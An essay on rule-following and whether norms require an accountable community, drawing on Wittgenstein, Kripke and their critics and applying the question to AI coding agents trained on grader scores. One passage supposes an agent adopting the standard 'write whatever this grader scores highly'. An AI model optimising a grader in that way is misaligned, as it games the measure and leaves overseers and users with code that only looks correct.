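# Whether norms can be learned without a community that holds the learner accountable

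## What separates following a norm from behaving regularly?

A norm is a standard by which an action can be correct or incorrect, whatever people actually do. Examples include the rules of chess, the spelling of a word, the duty to keep a promise and the custom of queuing in a shop. Williams and Gibbs, in *Norms*, trace the word to the Latin *norma*, a carpenter's square, which shows whether a corner is a right angle however many crooked ones the carpenter has already cut.

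Some philosophers hold that a standard of right and wrong performance exists only where people correct one another and accept correction in turn. Others think that a person alone, or perhaps an animal or a machine, can be subject to a norm without such a group. The dispute now has practical relevance because companies train AI models with programs that score the models' output. These programs correct a model repeatedly, but nobody asks the model for its reasons or has to listen to a reply.

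Four philosophers shape much of the discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) raised the modern problem of what it is to follow a rule, chiefly in sections 138 to 242 of his *Philosophical Investigations*. Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) examined what training contributes when a child learns to speak a language. Robert Brandom (born 1950) describes norms in terms of how people keep track of one another's commitments. John Haugeland (1945–2010) wrote about the standards that determine what can count as a thing of a given kind. His model case was chess, according to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*.

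### Regularities and norms

A regularity is a pattern in what happens, and breaking it is a violation only if there is also a norm against doing so. Everyday speech blurs this difference because "the norm" often means only what is usual. *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) gives the example of people for whom it is "the norm" to go to the bakery on Saturday mornings. Someone who stays in bed one Saturday breaks that pattern but does nothing wrong. A driver who runs a red light, however, does something wrong even in a town where most drivers do the same.

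Expectations differ in the same way. Schmidt and Rakoczy compare a descriptive expectation to a weather forecast, which is wrong if the rain it predicts doesn't come. When a driver violates a normative expectation by failing to stop, the driver is at fault, not the expectation.

A clock that loses exactly ten minutes every day behaves regularly but violates the norm of keeping correct time. If it lost nothing one day, it would follow the norm by breaking its own pattern. The norm comes from the people who tell the time by the clock, and nothing in the mechanism registers the lost minutes as a mistake.

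The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a common habit that is not a norm and a norm that apparently persisted though people rarely acted on it. Many people brush their teeth every morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of others, so the habit is not a shared rule. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik, a people of Uganda, hunted alone and avoided gifts so that they would not have to share or repay. An observer would have seen little sharing, but the hunters' efforts to escape the obligation make most sense if a norm of sharing was still in force. Other anthropologists have disputed Turnbull's portrait of the Ik, but the case only has to be possible to show that counting behaviour is a poor way to find norms.

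### Conforming and following

A person conforms to a norm if they behave as it requires for any reason, but they follow it only if they do so because they treat it as a standard they can fall short of. Suppose a teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks a class to continue by adding 2. A pupil who copies 12, 14, 16 from the next desk without thinking about adding anything conforms to the rule but doesn't follow it.

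Songbirds are a harder case than clocks. The young of many species listen to older birds and adjust their own singing until it matches. Schmidt and Rakoczy note that some philosophers extend norms to biological functions, so that a song which fails to serve its function would count as a failed performance. On that view the bird conforms to a norm, and even corrects itself, but it is less clear whether the bird follows the norm. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, points out that an air-conditioning system also corrects itself, returning a room to its target temperature after a gust of hot air. On Pettit's account, a person who follows a rule exercises the same kind of control, but consciously and with the aim of getting the answer right.

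A chess beginner can make the same move as someone who knows nothing about the game. Schmidt and Rakoczy imagine a toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward. The move accords with the rules, but to the toddler it is no different from pushing a toy car. The beginner, by contrast, responds to mistakes. If she slides a bishop along a row and notices, she takes the move back, and she protests when her opponent does the same. Psychologists therefore put much weight on whether a child corrects others without prompting. Such correction is good evidence that the child grasps the norm, but a child who grasps it may still stay silent out of shyness.

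The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar distinction for whole societies. According to Perry's *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance* (2012), Hart's theory holds that a society has a rule when its members behave in a certain way and also take a certain attitude to that behaviour. Perry argues that the theory has serious problems and that acceptance is the better basis.

Philosophers disagree about how much a rule-follower must have in mind. In an earlier book, Pettit required that a rule-follower conform intentionally. Boghossian (2005), in *Rules, Meaning and Intention*, objected, using the example of the rule "answer any email immediately upon receipt". To act on an intention to follow it, a person has to reason that if an email has just come in she should answer it, that one has just come in, and that she should therefore answer it. The last step relies on a rule of inference. If following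 any rule took an intention, following the rule of inference would take another intention and another inference to apply it, and so on without end. Boghossian adds that people seem to follow many grammatical rules that even linguists have failed to state.

Pettit's later account allows rule-following to be habitual. He compares the habitual rule-follower to a cowboy who strolls behind the herd and steps in only if an animal strays. Someone who reaches for a tomato without thinking is still in control if biting into a pepper instead would make her stop and look. A practised chess player who never thinks about how bishops move can still count as following the rule, because an illegal move would make her stop. "Treating something as a standard" is best read the same way, without requiring the follower to recite the rule or plan to keep it.

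### Sanction and accountability

A sanction is a response that rewards or penalises a performance, from a smile to exclusion. You are accountable when others are entitled to demand reasons from you, and to correct you, for how well you follow a norm. An electric fence penalises a cow at every touch, but the cow isn't accountable, because nobody is asking it for reasons and it couldn't give any. Accountability can also occur without a sanction. If a colleague asks why you left a meeting early, hears that your child was ill, and thinks no more about it, you have answered for what you did without being rewarded or penalised.

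Here, a community is two or more participants who assess one another's performances. These definitions do not make accountability part of every norm, because that would settle by definition much of what philosophers are arguing about. Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors, however, use accountability to distinguish social norms from other social practices in their 2013 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises.

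### A programmer and an AI agent

Programmers share a norm of leaving code that the next person can maintain, and this norm brings these distinctions together. Code can work today and still be so tangled that nobody can safely change it next year.

A junior programmer in her first job writes changes that work, but she copies the same twenty lines into three files and gives her variables names that only she understands. A colleague reads each change before it enters the shared code. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes this as reconstructing what she was trying to do and weighing it against the needs of the project. The colleague writes that one of her functions does two jobs and should be split in two. She may split it, or she may answer that the two steps must never run separately, and the colleague may withdraw the request. A month later she reviews the colleague's code and makes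 demands of her own.

Alami and Ernst (2024), in *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering*, interviewed 12 software engineers about accountability, which they take to involve expecting to have to explain one's actions to others. Some of it came from the employer, through performance reviews, bonuses and refused promotions. The rest developed among colleagues, from peers' expectations, concern for one's reputation and personal standards, and code review strengthened it. Engineers in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) likewise described a shared responsibility that worked like a social contract. When a language model reviewed their code, they still felt answerable to their own professional standards, but no longer to the team. These interviews describe how accountability feels to people who already work under it, so they don't show whether a programmer could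 learn the norm in some other way.

An AI agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs, can be given the same work, with an automated grader in place of the colleagues. The grader is a program that scores the agent's output, and those scores drive the agent's training. The simplest graders for code run a set of tests and record a pass or a fail. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends basing the reward on such results wherever they are available. Other graders are AI models. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, used both kinds to train coding agents at the Chinese company Xiaomi. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and tests separated the attempts that worked from those that failed. A second model then compared the working attempts, ran further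 checks where reading the code left a doubt, and ranked them on criteria such as avoiding needless changes and following the conventions of the existing code. Better-ranked attempts counted for more in training. The grading model had to cite evidence for every negative judgement, but the agent's training used only a number.

Code can score well and still be hard to maintain. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) examined 403 changes that AI agents proposed to make code easier to read, and found that they often came with lower maintainability and greater complexity on standard measures. A program that graded only comments and simple logic could reward changes that make the code harder for the next person to work with.

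Patel, Hou and colleagues tested this more directly in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026). They removed the working parts of some functions from real projects and had an AI agent rewrite them. They kept only the rewritten versions that passed the tests for the original behaviour, so the human and agent code did the same job as far as those tests could detect. Then they gave an agent a further task that built on each version. In 12 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer of these tasks when they built on agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Familiar measures of complexity mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest signs of trouble were small changes to how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. The models, among them GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, belong to an earlier generation, and an AI agent rather than a person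 did the further tasks, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current models or to human colleagues. The experiment does show that code can pass a test suite and still fall short of the norm that the junior programmer's reviewers care about.

An agent with high scores conforms to whatever its grader measures, but it may not conform to the norm of writing maintainable code. Even if its code were always maintainable, the agent might not be following that norm, just as a toddler who moves a pawn legally might not be following the rules of chess.

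### Three claims about community

The question of whether norms can be learned without a community that holds the learner accountable combines three claims, and a person can accept any one of them while doubting the others. The existence claim is that norms exist only if some community sustains them. Saul Kripke's 1982 reading of Wittgenstein ends in a similar claim about language, which Boghossian summarises as the claim that meaning is possible only in a communal setting. The learning claim is that a learner can acquire a norm only through correction within a community. The standing claim is that a norm binds a learner only if others can hold that learner to account.

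Suppose a woman learns chess at a club, where stronger players constantly correct her, and then spends the rest of her life alone on an island after a shipwreck. She carves a chess set and plays both sides. During one game she puts a knight on the wrong square, notices, and moves it back. Her history fits the learning claim, and her case is also consistent with the existence claim, since people elsewhere still play chess. But if the knight's first move was incorrect, a norm still binds her even though nobody can hold her accountable, so the standing claim looks false. Its defenders can save it by replying that others could still correct her if a ship came, but the claim then depends on people who will never arrive.

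Someone who learns chess from an old manual, in a house where nobody plays, is a problem for the claim that norms can be learned only in a community that holds the learner accountable. He works through the diagrams, checks his moves against the text and ends up playing a correct game, though no one has ever corrected his moves. The separate claim that norms exist only where communities sustain them can stand, because communities of players sustain chess. A defender of the learning claim will reply that he learned to read among people who corrected his mistakes. This reply narrows the claim to a learner's earliest norms, on which all later learning from books would depend. Evidence for or against the narrower claim has to come mainly from small children, who have few earlier norms to draw on.

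The remaining case is a visitor to a monastery who has studied the monks' rule of silence for years and could tell a novice exactly when it applies. She has learned the norm, but she doesn't violate it when she speaks in the guest house after evening prayers, because it binds only those who have taken vows. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe norms as general within a scope that may be very narrow, and she is outside the scope of this one. Knowing a norm is therefore not enough to be bound by it. Supporters of the standing claim will say that she is not bound because no monk is entitled to call her to account. Their opponents can reply that no monk is entitled to do so because the rule does not cover her. The case is compatible with both explanations, and much of the argument over accountability is about which one is right.

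The AI agent resembles both the pupil and the visitor. Programmers already sustain the norm of maintainable code, so the existence claim poses no problem for the agent. But if the learning claim is true, scores cannot teach the agent that norm unless the grader counts as a member of a community, and *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) takes the view that tools that evaluate code cannot bear responsibility. If the standing claim is true and nobody can hold the agent to account, an agent that writes tangled code has not violated a norm. Like the slow clock, it has only produced something its owners don't want.

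## Can past corrections fix what counts as right next time?

A teacher corrects what a pupil has already done, but the norm she is teaching also covers cases that neither of them has met. The norm of writing maintainable code, for example, applies to next year's program as much as to changes that colleagues have already reviewed. If a learner has only past corrections to learn from, something has to connect those corrections to the right answer in a new case. Wittgenstein's remarks on rules show how hard it is to say what that connection could be.

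### The pupil who writes 1004

In section 185 of *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher trains a pupil who can already write out the natural numbers to write other series, so that at the order "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. His exercises and tests go up to 1000. When she asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She objects, and he doesn't understand. He thought this was what she wanted, and may even insist that he went on in the same way. Going back over the old examples won't help, because he agrees with her about all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". He compares the pupil to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist.

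The teacher may protest that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. In one sense she did, but she probably wasn't thinking of that step when she gave the order, let alone of the step from 100034 to 100036. She could say that she meant him always to write the next number but one. That only gives him another sentence to apply, and they disagree about how to apply it at 1000. On Wittgenstein's account, when she says she knew all along that 1002 came next, she means something like "if someone had asked me at the time, I would have said 1002."

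Section 201 turns the difficulty into a paradox. A rule could not determine any course of action, because someone could always find one interpretation on which the action fits the rule and another on which it doesn't. Nothing would then either accord with a rule or conflict with it.

Wittgenstein thinks the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. He uses "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another, as the teacher does when she replaces "+2" with "the next number but one". The pupil still has to apply the new expression, and if he needed another interpretation each time, he would never write anything down. So there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation and that shows in what people do when they obey or break the rule. A walker who reaches a signpost usually just turns the way it points. Wittgenstein adds that her training explains how she came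 to do this, but that she goes by the signpost only if there is a custom of using signposts. This rules out the idea that one more explanation, spoken or silent, could settle the pupil's next step, but it leaves open what makes 1002 the right step.

### Addition and quaddition

Kripke's 1982 book raises this question with an example from arithmetic. Suppose you have only ever added numbers below 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because you have always used the plus sign for a different function, which Kripke calls quaddition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* defines x quus y as x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and as 5 otherwise.

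| Problem | Answer by addition | Answer by quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 and 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The two functions agree on 55 and 55 because the limit applies to the numbers you combine, not to the total. They also agree on every sum you have ever done, so every correction you have received fits both. For example, a teacher who marked "7 + 5 = 13" wrong was right under either function.

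Learning a method instead of a list of answers doesn't answer the sceptic, because the method is another expression of the rule, and the sceptic can reinterpret it just as the pupil reinterpreted "the next number but one". Suppose you learned to add two numbers by counting out a heap of marbles for each, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. The sceptic asks what you meant by "count". You have counted only a limited number of heaps, and perhaps you meant "quount", which is like counting except that it gives 5 when one of the heaps you joined held 57 marbles or more.

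Kripke agrees that the sceptic's suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about you makes it false, and the challenge is to find that fact.

The sceptic asks whether any fact settles what you meant, not how you know what you meant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sceptic grants you perfect memory and complete access to everything you have done and thought. If you still can't find anything that picks out addition, the sceptic concludes that there was nothing to find. The sceptic also accepts that 68 and 57 sum to 125 whatever anybody thinks, but 125 is the right reply to "68 + 57" only if the plus sign stands for addition. If no fact settles which function the sign stands for, no reply is correct or mistaken.

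Wright (2012) distinguishes between asking which rule a person has been following and asking what a rule she already grasps requires of her now. The quaddition example raises the first question. The pupil's case could raise either, because he would write the same numbers whether he had picked up an unusual rule and was following it faithfully or had learned to add 2 and made a mistake at 1000.

The solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf relies on agreement within a community. Many philosophers have first looked in the individual for the missing fact that determines which rule someone is following.

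### What the learner would have said

The obvious candidate is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass would break if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, you might have meant addition because you would have said 125 if asked yesterday for 68 + 57. Dispositions cover sums you have never done. They also distinguish the odd pupil from his classmates before any of them gets to 1000. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, argues that such differences tend to show early. He imagines a bricklayer whose foreman tells him to add bricks to a stack two at a time, and who takes this to mean four at a time after 1000. If he can't carry four bricks, he may react to the order quite differently from his workmates.

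Kripke makes three objections to the proposal. The first is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you heard the end of a question about them, so you have no disposition to answer it. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition to match addition for every number you could ever handle and to give 5 for the rest. Everything you have said or would say then fits both functions.

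A second difficulty is that people have dispositions to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Smith, who regularly fails to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If Smith means whatever function he is disposed to compute, he means one that gives 28 for 19 and 19, and his answer is correct. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989) gives the example of a person who, on a dark enough night, may be disposed to call a horsey-looking cow a "horse". If her dispositions determined what she meant, "horse" would mean "horse or cow", and she would have made no mistake.

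Kripke considers his third objection the most basic. A disposition concerns what you will say, but meaning addition by "plus" bears on what you should say, even when you are tired and will in fact say 115. He writes that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive". Brandom makes a version of this objection against attempts to equate norms with regularities.

### Dispositions under better conditions

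Blackburn denies that dispositions are finite in any damaging way. A glass could break at infinitely many places and angles. It is disposed to break on a rock near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Your disposition to add could extend beyond your lifespan in the same way. The answer you would accept for two enormous numbers is the one you would reach by repeating procedures you are already disposed to use, even though you would never repeat them often enough to get there. Blackburn grants that a sceptic could doubt whether the disposition carries on unchanged, but says that someone could equally doubt whether a brittle glass would break on the next occasion.

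In 1989 Boghossian also found the finitude objection unconvincing. Physicists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed, so a theory of meaning could perhaps appeal to an ideal adder. He warned that some idealisations are illegitimate. For example, a tortoise can't overtake a hare just because it would if it were much bigger and faster. But he thought it was up to Kripke to show that the ideal adder was illegitimate in the same way.

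Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, sides with Kripke. We only have to move a glass to imagine it breaking near Alpha Centauri, but to imagine a person taking in an arbitrarily long number, we have to change what kind of thing she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about a chess player who might beat Magnus Carlsen if her brain were the size of the universe, but who doesn't therefore have the potential to win the world championship now. It also objects to Blackburn's talk of repeating procedures, because using a procedure is already following a rule, and the sceptic asked what makes it true that anyone is following one rule and not another.

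Boghossian's reply seems right about numbers too large for anyone to grasp, but few norms outside mathematics depend on such cases. The teacher and the pupil disagreed about 1002, a number both could easily write, and programmers will face their next disputed function within the week. For norms like these, the problem of mistakes is more serious.

Blackburn replies that people are also disposed to withdraw and replace their answers. Suppose Smith adds 19 and 19 and gets 28. If someone lays out two groups of 19 marbles and gets him to count them all, he will probably change his answer to 38. His first answer was then a mistake by a standard that comes from his own further dispositions. This works for many ordinary slips, but not for a person who would never give up the wrong answer, or for one who writes 38, "checks" it and changes it to 28. Both of the second person's answers come from her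 dispositions, and 28 isn't a correction just because it came later.

Jared Warren (2020) counts only what people say in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and nothing is interfering with their thinking. On his proposal, they mean addition if, in such conditions, the share of their answers that differ from the sum shrinks towards zero as they answer more questions. Kripke had already objected that someone may keep forgetting to carry even when well rested and in pleasant surroundings. Boghossian adds that the best conditions depend on the creature. Jabba the Hutt, from the *Star Wars* films, might do his best arithmetic under harsh lights and without sleep, and he could still mean addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the more basic objection that a person who meant quaddition but kept giving sums by mistake would pass Warren's test, and it is hard to see how to exclude her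 without saying that in normal conditions people mean addition. Philosophers continue to refine the approach. For example, Båve (2020) requires only that the relevant statements about what a person would do are true often enough over a period.

Better conditions would not by themselves answer the third objection either. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, points out that salt is disposed to dissolve but does not dissolve in saturated water. Nobody thinks that the salt ought to have dissolved. She then gives her own account of where the "ought" comes from. Boghossian (1989) allows that the dispositional theory might capture a difference between how a person responds and how they should respond, if the chosen conditions were those in which the person's mind is working properly and if someone could say what "properly" means without mentioning meaning.

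### The appeal to simplicity

Preferring addition to quaddition because it is simpler doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic. Choosing the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well is usually a sensible way to find out which is true, but the sceptic asks what would make either of them true. Kripke and Wright also object that people don't infer what they mean from the best explanation of their past behaviour, but know straight away that 125 fits what they meant.

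David Lewis argued in a 1983 paper, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that simplicity helps fix what a person means, whether or not anyone uses it as evidence. He held that some properties are more natural than others because their instances really do resemble one another. Cases of adding are alike in a way that cases of quadding are not, because quadding involves doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. On his view, addition is therefore easier to mean, and a person whose behaviour fits both means addition. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both the properties of physical things and the functions of mathematics. Critics also say that Lewis's view makes it mysterious how people can know what they mean without first ranking the candidates for naturalness.

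Many real norms also have exceptions that past cases don't reveal. Every year from 1901 to 2099 that divides by four is a leap year, so everyone now alive has seen only evidence that fits the rule "every fourth year". But 2100 will not be a leap year, because in the Gregorian calendar a century year is a leap year only if it divides by 400. A child who learned from experience alone would learn the simpler rule and be wrong. Lewis could accept this, since the written rule and the habits of calendar makers are part of the behaviour that a meaning has to fit. But then the child is wrong about 2100 because of facts outside her own record.

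### Is meaning normative at all?

Kripke's third objection relies on the claim that if you mean addition by the plus sign, you ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Almost everyone accepts a weaker claim, that words have conditions of correct use. "Green" is true of grass and false of a ripe tomato, and Blackburn says that no philosopher can seriously deny correctness in this minimal sense. Philosophers disagree about whether these conditions also imply anything about what speakers ought to do.

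Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, and separately Anandi Hattiangadi, argue that the conditions for using a word correctly don't by themselves create obligations for speakers. On this view, calling a use incorrect only classifies it, as we classify sentences as true or false. Boghossian has come to share the doubt. He argues in his 2015 paper that using a word "incorrectly" need only mean applying it to something it isn't true of. Daniel Whiting defends a moderate version of the view that meaning is normative. He holds that meaning gives speakers permission to apply a word correctly and an obligation not to apply it incorrectly, but that other considerations can override both.

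Suppose a man says "it's raining" on a dry day to keep a friend from leaving. Both sides agree that his statement is false. Whiting can hold that the man broke an obligation that comes with the words, perhaps for a good enough reason. His opponents can hold that if the man did anything wrong, it was deceiving his friend, and that the meaning of "raining" put him under no obligation. A case that would force either side to give way is hard to find, because each can redescribe the other's examples.

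If the critics are right, Kripke's third objection to dispositional theories of meaning is much weaker. His points about finite dispositions and about mistakes still stand, since they assume only that some answers are correct and others incorrect. The criticism also doesn't affect norms that are plainly about what people should do. For example, programmers who share a norm of writing maintainable code expect one another to follow it, whether or not the meaning of "maintainable" obliges anyone to use the word in a particular way.

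### A record of scores

An automated grader leaves a learner with a finite record too. Suppose a grader has scored 10,000 functions written by an AI agent, all under 300 lines long, and has given full marks only to those that check their inputs. The scores fit the standard "always check inputs" and the standard "check inputs in functions under 300 lines, and leave the checks out of all others" equally well. The two standards first differ at 300 lines, as addition and quaddition first differ at 57. Scoring longer functions could rule out the second standard, but a similar one with a higher cutoff would still fit.

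One rival standard, "write whatever this grader scores highly", fits any record of scores, even where the grader has made a mistake. No further score from the same grader could be evidence against it. Similarly, a pupil who wants only to please his teacher follows a standard that fits every mark the teacher gives.

Part of this is the ordinary problem of induction, or how to draw conclusions about new cases from old ones. Programmers who already know that they want input checks everywhere can test whether training has produced an agent that writes them by giving it a task that needs a 400-line function and looking at the result. Each test gives them some evidence. They might still be wrong about the next task, but Kripke's puzzle doesn't make predicting it any harder.

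When the question is which standard makes the agent's next output correct, the parallel with quaddition is exact, and testing can't answer it. When the pupil writes 1004, his teacher learns what he does after 1000, but she still has to say whether it is right. Blackburn makes the point with two physically identical calculating machines. The makers of one wanted it to add, but a hardware fault makes it compute a bent function like quaddition. The makers of the other wanted the bent function. The same output is a malfunction in the first machine and correct in the second, so the standard comes from outside the machines. Two identical coding agents could differ in the same way if one company wanted input checks everywhere and another wanted them only in short functions. Blackburn doesn't think this has to hold for everything with dispositions, because some things, unlike a simple calculator,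 also review their answers and withdraw them.

Corrections from human colleagues have the same problem as corrections from a grader. Reviewers can give reasons as well as verdicts, but they give finitely many, and a learner could take each reason in a way they didn't intend, as the pupil did with "+2". Simply adding more reviewers doesn't help either. Blackburn observes that a whole community has done, and would ever do, only finitely many sums, so a sceptic can ask whether the community as a whole means addition or quaddition.

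## Could someone follow a rule entirely alone?

In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke grants the sceptic that no fact about anyone makes it true that they mean addition and not quaddition, so he doesn't look to the community for such a fact. He then explains why people may still say of one another that they mean addition.

### When people may say that Jones means addition

Kripke then asks when people are entitled to say "Jones means addition by 'plus'", and what use saying it is to them, instead of what would make it true. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says they may say it when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and when his wrong answers look like slips in a procedure they recognise. If Jones says that 68 and 57 make 115, he has probably forgotten to carry. If he says 5, and keeps giving answers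 like that, people lose grounds for saying he means addition.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Kripke's example of why it is useful to say what people mean by their words. A customer gives a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples", and the grocer counts aloud to five, handing over an apple at each number. The customer can rely on the grocer because they count alike. Saying that someone means five by "five" identifies them as someone others can rely on in this way. Kripke treats this agreement as a brute fact about human life. In his account, the community decides whom to treat as adding, but he denies that agreement makes 125 the sum of 68 and 57.

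If we consider Jones alone, the only condition left for saying that he ought to answer 125 is that he feels inclined to. If he felt inclined to answer 5, that would be just as acceptable, so whatever seems right to him is right. Kripke concludes that the idea of a rule guiding someone has no content if we consider that person in isolation.

Kripke accepts that a man alone on an island could follow rules. If we think of Robinson Crusoe as following rules, he writes, "we are taking him into our community" and applying our own tests to him. A Crusoe who passes those tests counts as following the rule even if he has never met us. Kripke's solution supports a version of the existence claim, because talk of rules makes sense only if there is a community that judges. It doesn't support the learning claim, since nobody need have taught or corrected Crusoe, or the standing claim, since the people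 who judge him may never be able to ask him for a reason.

Wright (1984) doubts that anyone could live with Kripke's solution, or even that it is coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives one reason for doubt. A sentence that doesn't state a fact still has correct and incorrect uses. Suppose the rule is to say "Jones means addition" when Jones agrees with us. A sceptic can suggest that the rule was always to say it when Jones agrees with us before 2050 or disagrees afterwards. Everything people have said so far fits both rules. If some fact settles which rule they are following, Kripke was wrong to give up on such facts. If none does, the sentence has no definite use for him to describe.

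### How alone is Crusoe?

Kusch (2002), in *Normativity and Community*, defends the more demanding view that rules, norms and standards of correctness can exist only within communities. He takes from the sociologist David Bloor a distinction between physical and social isolation. You are physically isolated whenever nobody else is around, but you are usually not socially isolated, because you still expect praise or blame and make plans that involve other people. A child living among wolves is isolated in both ways. Daniel Defoe's Crusoe grew up in human communities and then, by Kusch's count, spent 26 years alone. Readers will disagree about whether that made him socially isolated too.

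Kusch finds Kripke's treatment of Crusoe incoherent. People check whether someone is following a rule by talking to him, mainly to see whether he can explain himself. They can't do this with a Crusoe they never meet, so at most they can say that he conforms to a rule. Kripke could reply that Crusoe only has to be someone who would pass this test if asked. That is plausible for Defoe's Crusoe, but it is hard to know what asking would involve for a man who has never spoken to anyone.

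Philosophers have defended several views called "the community view." Kusch, building on a list by Colin McGinn, sorts these views and the individualist view by their requirements for rule-following.

| Version | What it takes to follow a rule | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Belonging now to a group whose other members follow the same rule | Bloor, Kusch |
| Strong | Belonging now to a group whose other members follow some rule or other | |
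| Past-tense | Having once belonged to a group whose other members followed rules | Norman Malcolm, Meredith Williams |
| Moderate | An existing group judges that the behaviour resembles its own in following that rule | Kripke |
| Weak | We can imagine a community that follows the rule | Christopher Peacocke |
| Individualist | An existing group judges that the behaviour resembles its own in following some rule or other | Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker |

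On the past-tense version, the shipwrecked chess player who moves her knight back is following the rules of chess because she once belonged to a club. On Kusch's version, she is following them only if she still counts as a member of a group that plays, which depends on whether her isolation is merely physical. The past-tense version is the closest to the learning claim, but it doesn't require that anyone in the club ever corrected her.

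### Ayer and Rhees on a Crusoe from birth

Most of the debate concerns whether a person who has never belonged to any group could have a solitary language, one that nobody else happens to share. Wittgenstein himself argued against the possibility of a language that nobody else could understand because its words refer to sensations only the speaker can know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, the dispute over whether language must actually be social began in 1954, when A. J. Ayer and Rush Rhees, a friend and former student of Wittgenstein, debated it in a pair of papers.

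Ayer imagined a Crusoe left alone on his island as an infant, before he could speak. This Crusoe would come to recognise the animals and plants around him, and Ayer saw no contradiction in supposing that he also made up names for them, since some human being must have been the first to use a symbol. Crusoe could also make mistakes. He might take a passing bird for a kind he had already named, when a closer look would have led him to call it something else.

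Ayer also considered the objection that Crusoe would have nobody to check his use of a name. He replied that checking has to stop somewhere. If you ask a neighbour whether you have used a word correctly, you still have to recognise the sounds she makes in reply. If you can recognise those sounds without a further check, Crusoe can recognise a bird without one.

Rhees answered that this Crusoe is very different from Defoe's, who arrived with a language. The infant might grow up to always make the same mark where he hides food, but ants behave regularly too. Rhees saw no sense in saying that the infant had used the mark wrongly, or given it a new meaning, if he one day did something quite different with it.

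If Ayer is right, all three claims about community are false. His Crusoe has a norm for using the bird's name, though no community sustains it, nobody taught it to him and nobody can hold him to it. If Rhees is right, the existence claim survives, at least for language. Both rely on what we would be willing to say about a case nobody has observed. The philosopher Leslie Stevenson, whom Kusch quotes, sees no reason why our concepts should guide us in such cases. Kusch is less pessimistic. He thinks the community view gains support if the individualists' stories turn out to be implausible when worked out in detail.

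### Repetition without company

In a 1984 book, Baker and Hacker agree that following a rule is a practice, but argue that a practice requires repeated action, but not more than one person. In an example that Kusch quotes, their Crusoe decorates his walls with a pattern of dashes and groups of three dots. He notices a group of four, looks annoyed, rubs out one dot and compares the marks nearby with his master pattern. Baker and Hacker think this behaviour shows that he is following a rule and what the rule is.

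Williams replies that nothing distinguishes Crusoe's correction from a change of mind. The rule may have permitted an exception, or what looked like annoyance may have been rebellion against the old pattern. But a stranger who watched a teacher cross out "1004" could explain her correction in similar ways, so this part of the reply would count against rules in communities too. Williams also says that Crusoe, from his own point of view, is only copying marks, constrained by nothing but his own whim. The real disagreement is over whether anything more constrains him, and the story of the dots doesn't settle that.

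McGinn, also writing in 1984, agrees with Baker and Hacker that meaning requires many occasions of use but not many users. He argues that if everyone else died while you were asleep, you would surely wake up still able to follow rules. Kusch objects that this only restates the view that rule-following depends on nothing outside the individual. The case is still awkward for Kusch's own version, on which you would lose the ability as soon as you no longer belonged to a group. The past-tense version is compatible with McGinn's conclusion, because you learned your rules before everyone died. The case therefore counts against the standing claim, since nobody is left to hold you to account, but not against the learning claim.

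McGinn also argues that every rule needs a first follower, its inventor. Kusch replies that whoever invented the rules of rugby couldn't have followed them alone, because rugby takes other players. That is true of rugby, but the inventor of a one-player card game could presumably follow its rules alone.

### Can you correct yourself?

Blackburn argues that a person's past and present selves are related much as members of a community are. If members may regard themselves as following one rule because they agree with each other, a person may do the same because she agrees with her earlier uses. He discusses a case, which several authors credit to Michael Dummett, of a Crusoe, alone since birth, who finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. Someone with a method soon finds that some moves don't have the result he expected. Blackburn writes, "System soon enforces recognition of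 fallibility" (quoted in Kloeg 2013, *Community Rules*). He also holds that whether Crusoe follows a rule doesn't depend on our tests, just as whether there is a tree on his island doesn't depend on the tests we use to decide that.

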